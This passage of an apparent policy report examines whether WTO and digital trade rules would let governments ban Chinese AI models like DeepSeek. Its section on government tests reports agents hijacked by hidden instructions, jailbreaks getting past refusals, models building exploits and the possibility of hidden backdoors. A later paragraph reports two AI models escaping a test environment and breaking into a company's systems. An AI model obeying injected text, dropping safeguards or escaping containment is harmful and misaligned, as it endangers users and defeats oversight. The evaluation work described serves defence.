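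China could answer that the two countries still have embassies in each other's capitals and trade hundreds of billions of dollars in goods a year. Saudi Arabia, by contrast, had cut all "diplomatic, consular and economic relations" with Qatar, as the Hinrich Foundation's *Testing the limits of WTO security exceptions* notes. Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, and in April 2026 Trump was preparing to visit Beijing, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. China could also cite the two governments' 2024 talks on AI risks, and any talks on AI incidents, as ordinary cooperation.

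The United States could reply that rivals often talk because the danger is high. Washington and Moscow, for example, set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis nearly led to nuclear war. But the United States also held back from putting DeepSeek on the Entity List because it feared raising tensions with Beijing, and that would be harder to explain. A panel might doubt that relations had already broken down if Washington was still trying to protect them.

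A panel that followed the Hong Kong ruling, which required a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations, would probably find no emergency. The United States would have a better chance under the 2019 panel's wider definition, which included "heightened tension or crisis". A Chinese blockade of Taiwan would almost certainly meet both definitions.

### Whether hacking or rivalry can be enough

Scholars who have studied cyber threats mostly doubt that the exception covers them. *The Trade – (Cyber)security Dilemma*, an article on GATS, argues that a large majority of cybersecurity measures fall outside the circumstances the exception lists. It adds that panels would have to weigh trade against security when the politics and the technology are both uncertain, and recommends diplomacy and cooperation between regulators instead. *Cyberspace as a fifth dimension of national security* (2023) also concludes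 that the exception will not let governments respond to cyber threats within WTO rules. *National security and intellectual property protection of critical technologies* (Li and Kasap, 2025) notes that the WTO's security clauses don't address cybersecurity and that lawyers have traditionally read them narrowly.

Still, the text does not require an emergency to involve soldiers. If a foreign state used malware to shut down hospitals and power stations, a panel would have little reason to treat the attack differently from sabotage with explosives.

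Spying is a weaker basis for an emergency because governments commonly spy even on their allies and go on trading with them. If spying were enough, most large countries could claim a permanent emergency with one another, and the heading would limit almost nothing.

Volt Typhoon falls between spying and attack, because the group seems to have prepared for sabotage without carrying it out. Ambassador Pagán's objection that a government shouldn't have to wait for irreparable damage is most persuasive in a case like this, since a country that finds foreign hackers in its water system has good reason to act before they do damage. A panel could accept this and still ask whether relations as a whole had become grave enough to meet the test.

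A lasting rivalry is hard to call an "emergency" because the word normally means a departure from the usual state of affairs. The United States could argue that it is again preparing for a possible war, as it was from 1939 to 1941, the period the American drafters had in mind. China could answer that the two countries have been rivals for well over a decade without fighting, and may be rivals for decades more.

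### Timing and motive

If an emergency exists, the timing condition is easy to meet, because the United States only has to adopt the ban while the emergency lasts. A long emergency still counts, as the Russian case showed. But the United States would have to say roughly when this one began. Pointing to the past twenty years of Chinese hacking would describe normal relations rather than an emergency, while pointing to a recent event might exclude a ban adopted before it.

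A ban written into a permanent statute would raise a further doubt. GATS requires members to report when their security measures end, which suggests that negotiators expected such measures to be temporary.

The United States could also easily name an essential security interest, such as keeping officials' data away from a foreign government or protecting the power grid. China's best reply is that Washington really wants to protect American AI companies, and China could quote American officials to support this. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a September 2025 press release, includes a statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "American AI dominates" and a promise of continued US leadership in AI. The House Homeland Security Committee complains that Chinese developers offer models at prices that American companies struggle to match.

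Mixed motives did not defeat Russia's defence, and they wouldn't necessarily defeat an American one. But Russia could rely on a well-documented armed conflict. Without one, the United States would have to explain exactly what DeepSeek might do and to whom.

### What government tests found

Much of the official evidence comes from the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

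CAISI's 2025 evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. Some tests involved agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks such as sorting email. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads. According to NIST, agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents using leading American models. In a simulated workspace, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away passwords.

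CAISI also tried a common "jailbreak", a way of wording a request to get round a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model then responded to 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

GLM-5.2, a newer model from the Chinese company Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), resisted hijacking much better. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the 31 publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against it. It also appeared to resist custom-made attacks better than the other open-weight models tested, though less well than the American closed models. Developers can therefore make models more resistant to hijacking, and China could argue that results for DeepSeek's 2025 models don't justify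 banning the company's later ones. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so the results don't show how Zhipu treats the data of people who use its hosted service.

Other tests measured how much the models could help a hacker. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it refused none of 10 tasks that asked for an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) without stating a malicious purpose.

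*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. UK AISI and CAISI asked Kimi K3 to build the most powerful exploits it could from 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. It scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. It never ran code of its choice on the target, whereas the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

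The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so it was easier to attack than a well-run company's network would be. The institutes turned off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability.

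Chinese open models have been catching up with the leading closed models in cyber capabilities. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In September, CAISI found that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, was the most capable open-weight model yet at hacking. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it can build complete exploits by itself, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. They published this for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu.

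These tests give the United States good evidence that some Chinese models are insecure or useful to hackers. None of their results shows a backdoor, which is behaviour that a developer hides in a model until a particular input triggers it. Most of the tests weren't designed to find one, and the House committees warn that ordinary evaluations may miss such behaviour. But a government could give that warning about any model whose training it didn't supervise. If the United States has better evidence, it may be secret. The committees' report has a classified annex, which the United States could refuse to show a panel.

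### The joint advisory on copying

In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, in which a developer asks a strong model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) names the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

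According to CyberScoop, the advisory describes the copying as the core of the companies' strategy. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* gives details for each company. For instance, the agencies say DeepSeek has run organized campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024, and they describe the use of fraudulent accounts.

The advisory is serious evidence about how the companies behave, but it does little to support a ban on using their models. It covers what the companies took from American developers, which doesn't make DeepSeek any less safe for a bank to use. A ban on DeepSeek's service also wouldn't stop the copying, which happens through accounts with American companies. Washington could argue that a ban makes copying less profitable. China would reply that protecting American developers from imitation is a commercial aim, usually pursued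 through intellectual property law.

### Which risks each ban would reduce

A Chinese model can pose several risks, and the four example bans reduce different ones. Its developer might collect users' data. The model might behave in harmful ways that users don't notice, or it could help attackers. Users could also come to depend on a supplier that answers to Beijing.

| Ban | Data access | Hidden behaviour | Help for hackers | Economic dependence |
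|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency ban | Lower for official data | Lower on official systems | No change | Lower for the government |
| Hosted-service ban | Much lower | Little change, because people can still run the weights | Little change | Lower for the company's paid service |
| Weights ban | Possibly higher | Lower for copies run locally | Little change | Lower for free models |
| Derivative-product ban | Little change | Lower in finished products | Little change | Lower where the model is hardest to remove |

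Concerns about data best justify a ban on the hosted service, because it stops users from sending their questions to the company's servers. They don't justify a ban on the weights at all because, as AISI notes, privately hosted weights send nothing back to the developer. If the United States banned the weights but left the hosted service legal, some users would probably switch to servers in China. A panel could reasonably find that such a ban had no plausible link to protecting data.

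The United States would need another reason for a weights ban, and the most promising is the risk of hidden behaviour. A model that writes software for a power company could introduce a weakness even if it never contacts its developer. The panel wouldn't require proof that the ban was the best response, or even a very good one. It would probably accept the link between the ban and the security risk more readily if the ban covered only critical infrastructure than if it also covered students' laptops.

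None of the bans would do much against hackers. Attackers abroad could keep using the weights, and criminals in the United States would be unlikely to obey a ban. The House committees report that an attacker who breached South Korean banks in September and October 2026 used a Chinese tool powered by a DeepSeek model. An American ban would not have stopped that attack. Hackers can also misuse American models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organizations in 2025. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

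A ban could even deprive cyber defenders of a useful tool. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, in its response, according to *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026). This wouldn't defeat the American defence, because governments may choose security measures that have drawbacks. But China could cite it as a good example of a Chinese model making an American company safer.

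Economic dependence on foreign models is a concern, though often a commercial one. According to the House committees, new licences require some large users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company that has already downloaded a model can keep running it, but it might lose access to better versions. That could threaten national security if the company runs a power grid, but for a restaurant chain it would be a business risk.

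### Models that armies also use

The United States might not have to prove an emergency if it relied on the military supply heading, which under GATS covers services supplied "directly or indirectly" to provision a military establishment. No panel has ruled on how this heading would apply to AI. *The National Security Exception at the WTO* notes that governments have relied only on the emergency heading to justify their measures.

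There is evidence that China's armed forces use the same models as everyone else. According to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), the House committees cite purchasing records in which the military sought servers that could run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system. The military has also looked into using Chinese models to write software and medical records. People linked to a military cyber intelligence unit visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026, though what they discussed isn't known.

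But the hosted-service ban restricts a different trade, DeepSeek's supply of services to Americans. When DeepSeek drafts a letter for a dentist in Ohio, it is not directly provisioning the Chinese army. The United States could argue that it does so "indirectly", because money and data from American customers help DeepSeek improve models that the army then uses. However, the heading also requires that the supply be "for the purpose of" provisioning a military establishment, and DeepSeek's purpose in serving the dentist is to gain a customer.

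The argument is even weaker for models with open weights. An army can download them without telling the developer and run them on a network that isn't connected to the internet. If that made such a model a military supply for every user, a free spreadsheet program that soldiers use to plan their leave would be one too.

The heading fits other measures much better, such as a refusal to sell computing services to the Chinese military or a rule barring companies that serve American bases from using Chinese models. Neither measure would justify keeping DeepSeek from the general public.

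### Ukraine, Taiwan and the European Union

Ukraine would have a very strong defence if it banned a Russian model. The 2019 panel found that there had been an emergency in relations between the two countries since 2014, and Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine could argue that Russian authorities might read users' questions or use the model to spread propaganda, and a panel would probably not require much more. Even a ban on the model's weights would probably pass, because few people would expect a country to trust an invader's software. Ukraine would have to justify the ban more carefully if it kept it long after a stable peace.

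A Taiwanese ban on a Chinese model would be harder to defend than Ukraine's, but easier than an American one. China threatens Taiwan with force and has refused official contact with its government since 2016. China could point to the large trade that continues between them to deny that there is an emergency. But the military threat is aimed at Taiwan itself, so Taiwan wouldn't have to show how a crisis elsewhere affected its own security. China might also prefer not to bring a WTO complaint, because it regards Taiwan as part of its territory and would have to treat it as a separate member with its own rights.

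The European Union would probably lose if it used the security exception to defend a ban on an American model, though it does have a reason to worry about depending on one. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from Americans, so it switched the models off worldwide. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the shutdown abruptly cut off companies and public bodies in allied countries.

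That episode shows that dependence on a foreign model can be a security problem even between allies. But the United States and most EU countries are still in the same military alliance, and a dispute over access to software is far less serious than a breakdown in relations. The link between the ban and the threat would also be awkward, since the EU would be cutting off its own users because the United States might do so later. The EU could argue that a ban would push companies towards European models before the next interruption, but a panel would probably not consider that argument unless it first found that there was an emergency.

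## Bans defended as protecting privacy or public order

A government that can't show an emergency can still try to justify its measure under the general exceptions. These cover ordinary aims such as protecting privacy, so a country could use them to defend a ban on a Chinese AI service even if its relations with China were good. But a panel would review the ban much more closely, deciding for itself whether it is necessary and checking whether the government applies it fairly.

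Most governments that try this defence lose. Public Citizen, an American advocacy group critical of the WTO, put the failure rate at 96 per cent. A government can lose even when its reasons are good, as the United States did in its gambling dispute with Antigua.

### What the exception for services covers

Article XIV of GATS lists the aims that can excuse a breach. Paragraph (a) covers measures "necessary to protect public morals or to maintain public order". Paragraph (c) covers measures needed to enforce other laws that comply with GATS, including laws that protect people's privacy when companies process their personal data.

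A footnote allows the public order defence only against a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society, a limit that doesn't apply to the public morals defence. The panel in the gambling case defined public morals as a community's standards of right and wrong, and later adjudicators let each country apply its own values. According to *International Trade Law and Data Ethics* (2021), panels have accepted aims as varied as fighting money laundering in Colombia and widening internet access in Brazil.

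Shang and Du, in *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies*, argue that public morals could even justify sanctions on AI products that threaten national security or fundamental rights. If they are right, a government could bring its security concerns under the general exceptions without having to show that an emergency exists. But their argument assumes that the sanction also passes the necessity test and satisfies the article's opening clause, which are the hardest requirements to meet.

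The opening clause, as set out in the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, bars a government from applying its measure in a way that amounts to "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where like conditions prevail" or to a disguised restriction on trade.

GATT's Article XX has a similar opening clause and also covers public morals, but it doesn't mention public order or privacy. If model weights are goods, a government defending a ban on privacy grounds would have to rely on the more general clause on enforcing other laws.

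### How a panel decides whether a ban is necessary

Suppose a country blocks all foreign online pharmacies to keep out fake medicines, and another country complains. A panel would work through four questions.

1. **How important is the aim?** Protecting people from fake medicines matters a great deal, which makes it easier to justify a strict measure.
2. **How much does the ban contribute to the aim?** The government needs evidence that foreign websites actually sell fakes.
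3. **How much trade does the ban stop?** This one stops all of it, so the government needs a stronger case on the first two questions.
4. **Could a milder measure do the same job?** The complainant might propose licensing honest foreign pharmacies.

The government has to show that its ban is much closer to indispensable than to merely helpful. It must explain why any alternative the complainant proposes wouldn't work, but it doesn't have to rule out every other possible alternative. It can reject an alternative that exists only in theory, costs far too much or gives less protection than the government has chosen to provide.

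### Why the United States lost the gambling case

The United States defended three federal laws against remote gambling by arguing that such gambling encouraged money laundering, fraud, organized crime, and underage and compulsive gambling. The panel agreed that these were very important concerns, and found specific evidence linking remote gambling to all of them except organized crime. It noted that online bets are fast and almost anonymous. But it held that the bans were not necessary, because the United States had refused Antigua's invitation to negotiate.

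The WTO Appellate Body reversed that finding in 2005. It reasoned that the outcome of negotiations is uncertain, so a panel can't compare them with a ban. Antigua had proposed no other suitable alternative, and the Appellate Body accepted that the American laws were necessary to protect public morals or maintain public order.

The United States then failed under the opening clause because it had to prove that its ban applied equally to everyone and had not done so. It had argued that its laws treated American and foreign companies alike, but Antigua pointed to another law, the Interstate Horseracing Act, which seemed to let American companies take bets on horse races by telephone or online. The United States replied that this civil law could not implicitly repeal criminal ones, but did not convince the panel. According to the WTO report on the appeal, the Appellate Body never decided whether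 the act really allowed such betting.

Antigua's complaint about enforcement was less successful. It named four American betting companies that had apparently not been prosecuted, while an Antiguan operator had gone to prison. The Appellate Body thought a handful of cases proved little without evidence of how many companies there were and why prosecutors had or had not brought charges.

An exemption for local companies can therefore defeat a ban that is otherwise justified, but a government may be able to fix the exemption without giving up the ban. In 2014, the EU's ban on seal products also failed under the opening clause, because its exception for Inuit hunters worked much better for Greenland than for Canada. The EU changed the exception and kept the ban.

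### Italy's order against DeepSeek

In 2025, privacy regulators in Italy, South Korea and Germany took action against DeepSeek. No WTO member has challenged these actions, but they show what a privacy defence might look like.

Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, asked DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 how it handled Italians' data. DeepSeek replied that it hadn't entered the Italian market, that EU privacy law didn't apply to it, and that it had removed its app from Italian stores. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. The order relies on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The Garante found, among other breaches, that DeepSeek stored data in China without the required safeguards, had no representative in the EU and published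 its privacy policy only in English.

The order was only partly effective. Longo, in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, explains that Italian authorities can make internet providers block pirated football and illegal betting, but not services that breach privacy law. The competition authority's decision, AGCM (2025), still described DeepSeek's website as accessible from Italy in December 2025. There is no known decision lifting the privacy order.

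If China complained, Italy would have a good defence. Privacy is a legitimate aim under Article XIV, and a ban can contribute to its aim without working perfectly. China could argue that Italy should have given DeepSeek time to correct its practices. Italy could answer that this was not realistic with a company that denied that the law applied to it. That answer is weaker now that DeepSeek has attended a hearing at the competition authority and offered to change its service.

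Italy can also show that it has acted against American companies. The privacy blog datenschutz notizen notes that the regulator temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023. In July 2026, the regulator fined the American company behind Character.AI €158,000, partly for giving users too little information and appointing an EU representative late, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. China could ask why that company was fined while DeepSeek had to stop processing data. Italy would probably point to DeepSeek's storage of data in China and its initial refusal to accept EU law.

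### South Korea's and Germany's actions

South Korea's regulator found that DeepSeek had sent data to three companies in China and one in the United States without users' consent, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). The data included what users typed. The regulator relied on South Korea's privacy law. It told DeepSeek to delete the prompts it had transferred and find a lawful basis for any further transfers, The Express Tribune reported. It also recommended that DeepSeek appoint a local representative, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data*.

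New downloads of DeepSeek in Korea stopped in February 2025 and resumed on 28 April, after the company published a Korean privacy policy and accepted some of the recommendations (The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*). Digital Policy Alert lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025.

This is the easiest of the three actions to defend, because the restriction was temporary and DeepSeek could end it by changing its practices. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025), an official acknowledges that ChatGPT also sends data abroad, but says DeepSeek failed to tell users or get their permission. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, notes that the regulator has also acted over data transfers by Kakao Pay, a South Korean company. That makes it hard to argue that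 the regulator singles out Chinese companies.

In Germany, the Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025) relied on Article 46(1) of the GDPR, which requires safeguards for data sent to countries whose privacy protection the EU hasn't recognized as adequate. In May 2025 the commissioner told DeepSeek to remove its apps from German stores, stop sending data to China or meet the legal conditions for sending it. DeepSeek did none of these, and on 27 June the commissioner reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. Regulators from three other German states joined the notice, according to Digital Policy Alert.

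Apple and Google had to review the notice but didn't have to remove the apps, and neither is known to have removed them because of it. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* questions whether app stores should have to judge complicated disputes about data transfers. Germany could argue that any removal would be the company's own decision and not a government measure. That argument might fail, because in 1988 a GATT panel treated Japanese officials' informal guidance to chip exporters as a government restriction.

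Berlin's demand would probably pass the necessity test, since DeepSeek could have kept its apps in Germany by protecting the data properly, but discrimination is a bigger problem. *International Trade Law and Data Ethics* notes that the GDPR may breach the most-favored-nation (MFN) rule because data can flow freely only to selected countries. American companies can join a scheme that the EU recognizes as adequate, while Chinese companies have no such scheme. The EU could reply that it judges every country's privacy protection by the same standard, and that its highest court struck down two earlier arrangements with the United States, in 2015 and 2020, because of American surveillance.

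### Why privacy fits a hosted-service ban better than a weights ban

A ban on the hosted service clearly contributes to privacy, and it leaves people free to run the model's weights themselves or use them through another company. The government could therefore argue that it has stopped only the part of the trade that puts data at risk.

China might propose that DeepSeek store the data on local servers instead. The government imposing the ban could answer that a server in Frankfurt offers little protection if engineers in Hangzhou can log in to it. It would find it harder to reject an independent local operator with sole access to the data, or regular audits to confirm that no data leaves the country.

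The example hosted-service ban is also weak because it names a single company. If the government blocks DeepSeek but allows Alibaba's chatbot, which is subject to the same Chinese laws, a panel would want to know why. A general rule based on risk would be safer, and it would also help against a discrimination claim.

A privacy defence of the weights ban would probably fail at the second question, because weights run locally send no data to the developer.

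### Milder alternatives to a weights ban

A government defending a ban on model weights would need another aim, such as preventing sabotage by a model that secretly writes insecure code. It could call such sabotage a threat to public order. China would then propose less restrictive measures, and whether these would be adequate depends on the risk.

Local hosting keeps data away from the developer, but it doesn't remove harmful behaviour hidden in the model. It would reduce that risk only if the operator also restricted what the model could do, for example by keeping it off the internet.

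**Audits** could find ordinary security flaws, and the United States would struggle to call audits impractical because CAISI already tests Chinese models. But no current test can guarantee that a model has no backdoor. In the asbestos case, the Appellate Body let France reject "controlled use" as inadequate because France aimed to stop the health risk completely. A government could take the same position on backdoors, but it would have to explain why it accepts the risk from other models that nobody has fully checked.

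**Labelling** works best for risks that users can deal with themselves. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority accepted DeepSeek's promise to show a permanent notice in Italian telling users to check its answers. DeepSeek could be fined up to €10 million for breaking its promises, according to The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026). The authority accepted similar promises from the French company Mistral (The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*). A label could also warn users about political bias, but it wouldn't protect a bank from an undiscovered flaw.

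**Limits in critical sectors** are the best alternative China could propose to a full ban. A government could keep Chinese models out of power stations and hospitals but let students use them for translation. The House committees have recommended restrictions of this kind, and the Trump administration has considered a disclosure rule. China could cite both as evidence that US policymakers see workable options short of a full ban. The United States would have to show that ordinary private use also creates a serious risk, which would be difficult on the public evidence. A ban limited to critical systems would have a much better chance of surviving a challenge.

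### How China could defend its own barriers

China could use the same exceptions if the United States challenged its exclusion of foreign AI services. It would probably argue that its content rules protect public morals, and that a chatbot calling for the overthrow of the socialist system threatens public order. A panel would be unlikely to reject these aims, because each country may apply its own values.

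Necessity would be harder to prove. In the 2009 dispute over publications and films, China relied on GATT's public morals clause to defend rules that let only selected state-owned companies import certain products, partly so that those companies could screen the content. The Appellate Body found that China hadn't shown these rules to be necessary, because the government could do the screening itself. The United States could make a similar argument about AI and propose that China let foreign models take the same safety tests as Chinese ones.

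China could reply that a company can change a model on a foreign server the day after it passes a test. The United States might then propose repeated tests, or a version hosted in China that the company can't update without approval. China already has to deal with updates to domestic models, so it would need to explain why foreign models require a complete block.

China could also have trouble meeting the opening clause. China's content rules apply to Chinese companies too, but a panel might find the system discriminatory if many Chinese services had passed the assessment and foreign companies had never had a real chance to apply. The United States would need evidence of actual refusals, which would be harder to find because OpenAI and Anthropic chose not to offer their services in China. China would have to explain why a block is necessary, which would be hard to do without admitting that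 the block exists.

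## Digital trade agreements and their security clauses

Some governments have signed newer trade agreements whose promises fit AI better than those in GATS. Under them, even a ban on a model's weights can clearly break a rule. But the United States and China have no such agreement with each other, and the agreements with the strongest promises also leave governments freer to act on security grounds.

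The main digital trade agreements are the CPTPP, a trans-Pacific agreement whose members include Japan, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom, and the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA). Chile, New Zealand and Singapore founded a smaller one, the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA), in 2020, and South Korea joined in 2024.

### Equal treatment for digital products

USMCA's digital trade chapter bars members from giving each other's digital products "less favorable treatment" than "other like digital products". The CPTPP rule is almost identical. According to Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, digital products include computer programs, text, images and any "other product that is digitally encoded", if it can be sent electronically and was "produced for commercial sale or distribution".

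Model weights fit this definition well, whether or not they count as a program. A complainant doesn't have to prove that they are a good or a service, because a CPTPP footnote leaves that question open. It also doesn't have to find a matching entry in a schedule.

Coverage is less certain for weights released for free. If "commercial" describes distribution as well as sale, a government defending a ban could argue that a model given away isn't covered. The developer's government could answer that companies often publish weights to attract paying customers.

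If the United States banned the weights of a model from Cohere, a Canadian AI company, but left similar American and French models legal, Canada could complain that its product was treated worse than both. A footnote confirms that products from outside the agreement count in the comparison, so this one rule provides much of the protection of both national treatment and MFN.

The rule also protects products created in a member country, regardless of who made their parts. If a Canadian company retrained DeepSeek's weights and sold the result as a coding tool, Canada could argue that the tool was a Canadian digital product. Canada would therefore have a better claim against the derivative-product ban under USMCA than under GATS. The United States could reply that tools built on a distrusted model are not "like" other coding tools.

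The rule applies less clearly to a hosted chatbot, because the model never leaves the supplier's server. USMCA applies its services chapter to services delivered electronically. That chapter, like the CPTPP's, covers all sectors except those excluded by the agreement or a member's list of reservations, so a complainant wouldn't have to match a chatbot to a heading in a 1991 services classification, as it would under GATS.

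DEPA repeats the promise on digital products, but its members only "affirm their level of commitments." They also excluded the rule from DEPA's dispute procedure. This changes little for Chile, New Zealand and Singapore, which are already in the CPTPP. South Korea isn't, so it could protest under DEPA but couldn't take a ban to arbitration there.

None of this helps much against the agency ban. The digital trade chapters of USMCA and the CPTPP both exclude government procurement.

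### Data, servers and source code

USMCA also forbids members to "prohibit or restrict" cross-border transfers of information for the business of a company that the chapter protects. A ban on a hosted service does this by stopping users' questions from reaching the server.

The rule applies wherever the data goes. A Canadian engineering firm with an office in New York could therefore argue that an American block on DeepSeek restricts data transfers for its business, even though China isn't a member of the agreement. Only Canada could bring that claim, and the United States could defend the block as necessary for a legitimate public policy aim. The CPTPP has a similar rule and exception. DEPA repeats the CPTPP commitment, which is again unenforceable under DEPA.

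USMCA is stricter than the CPTPP on where servers are located. A government may not require a company to "use or locate computing facilities" in its territory as a condition of doing business there, and the rule has no public-policy exception of its own. The CPTPP's version has one, and DEPA again follows the CPTPP. These rules make some compromises short of a ban harder. If the United States allowed Cohere's chatbot only on American servers, it would breach USMCA unless one of the agreement's wider exceptions applied.

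Rules on source code similarly restrict inspections. Under USMCA, a government may not demand a foreign company's source code, or "an algorithm expressed in that source code", as a condition for selling or using its software. The CPTPP rule doesn't mention algorithms, and it covers only mass-market software that isn't used for critical infrastructure. DEPA has no comparable rule.

It isn't clear whether USMCA protects a model's weights in this way. The agreement defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps", but weights are numbers that those steps use. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026), from an association of trade compliance professionals, calls this an interpretive dispute and had found no formal proposal on it by October. In Canada, Policy Options (2026) treats the source code article as a structural problem for the country's future AI rules.

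The source code rule won't stop a government from banning a model, because a ban doesn't require access to the model's code. The rule matters more to a government that would rather inspect a model than ban it. Even then, regulators may demand code for a specific investigation, and they can test a model's behaviour without seeing its code, as CAISI does.

### Security clauses without a list

USMCA and the CPTPP, like GATS, excuse measures needed to protect public morals, public order or privacy. Their security clauses differ much more from the WTO text. *Exceptions and General Provisions*, the chapter that the CPTPP uses (published by DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry), lets a member apply measures "that it considers necessary" to protect "its own essential security interests". The clause doesn't require a war, an emergency or a link to military supplies. USMCA has the same wording in the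 text published by Global Affairs Canada.

| Agreement | Who judges necessity | Circumstances the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| WTO agreements | The government | Nuclear materials, military supply, or war or another emergency in international relations |
| CPTPP, USMCA and DEPA | The government | None |
| RCEP, general clause | The government | The WTO list, with national emergencies and the protection of critical public infrastructure added |
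| RCEP, rules on data and servers | The government | None, and other members may not dispute the measure |

The wording comes from American investment treaties. In 2004 the United States made the security clause in its model treaty explicitly self-judging, and negotiators carried the clause into the original Trans-Pacific Partnership, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Essential Security for the United States in TPP and Beyond* (2015). The United States withdrew in 2017, but the remaining countries kept the clause in the successor agreement, the CPTPP.

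The main argument that defeated the United States at the WTO relied on the list's three headings. Removing the list makes that argument unavailable, because a panel no longer has an emergency requirement to apply.

A panel might still ask whether a government was acting in good faith. If a country banned foreign crossword apps and cited national security, a panel could doubt that any security interest was involved. Under the United States' older agreement with Peru, if a member invokes the clause, a panel "shall find that the exception applies". The CPTPP and USMCA have no such sentence, so a complainant could argue that their drafters left some room for review. A defending government could answer that the words "it considers" already rule out review.

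Even with some review, a government with specific evidence about a model would probably win. Japan could point to China's laws on access to data, or to CAISI's tests of DeepSeek, without having to show that its relations with China had broken down. The United States would find it harder to explain a ban on Cohere, but it wouldn't have to show an emergency in its relations with Canada either. These clauses excuse breaches only of their own agreements. If Canada also brought a WTO case, the United States would still have to meet the WTO test.

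The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), signed in 2020, links China with Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and the ten countries then in ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc. It has no rule requiring equal treatment of digital products, and provides only for further talks on source code. It limits when members can require companies to use local servers, but allows any measure a member considers necessary for its essential security. IELP Blog's *RCEP's Airtight Data Localization Security Exception* (2021) quotes the unusual sentence that comes next in the agreement: "Such measures shall not be disputed by other Parties."

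RCEP's rule on data transfers protects security measures in the same way. If Japan blocked DeepSeek's servers on security grounds, China couldn't challenge the block under that rule. China also couldn't take the block to an RCEP panel under any other part of the e-commerce chapter, because members excluded the whole chapter from dispute settlement.

China could still rely on Japan's promises in RCEP's services chapter, where that protection doesn't apply. Japan would then need the general security clause, which lists the circumstances it covers. A ban limited to power grids, water systems and communications would fit under critical infrastructure, even without a war or emergency. A ban on use by the general public would be harder to fit there.

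### Who owes what to whom

| Agreement | Members | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPTPP | Japan, Canada, Australia, the United Kingdom, Malaysia and others | Not a member | Applied in 2021 |
| USMCA | United States, Canada, Mexico | Member | Not a member |
| DEPA | Chile, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea | Not a member | Applied in 2021 |
| RCEP | China, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and ASEAN countries | Not a member | Member |
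| Agreement on Electronic Commerce | 67 WTO members | Not a participant | Participant |

No agreement in the table includes both the United States and China. Their 2020 "phase one" trade deal covers forced technology transfer but has no rule on equal treatment for digital products. China would therefore have to rely mainly on the WTO to challenge a ban on DeepSeek across the whole US market.

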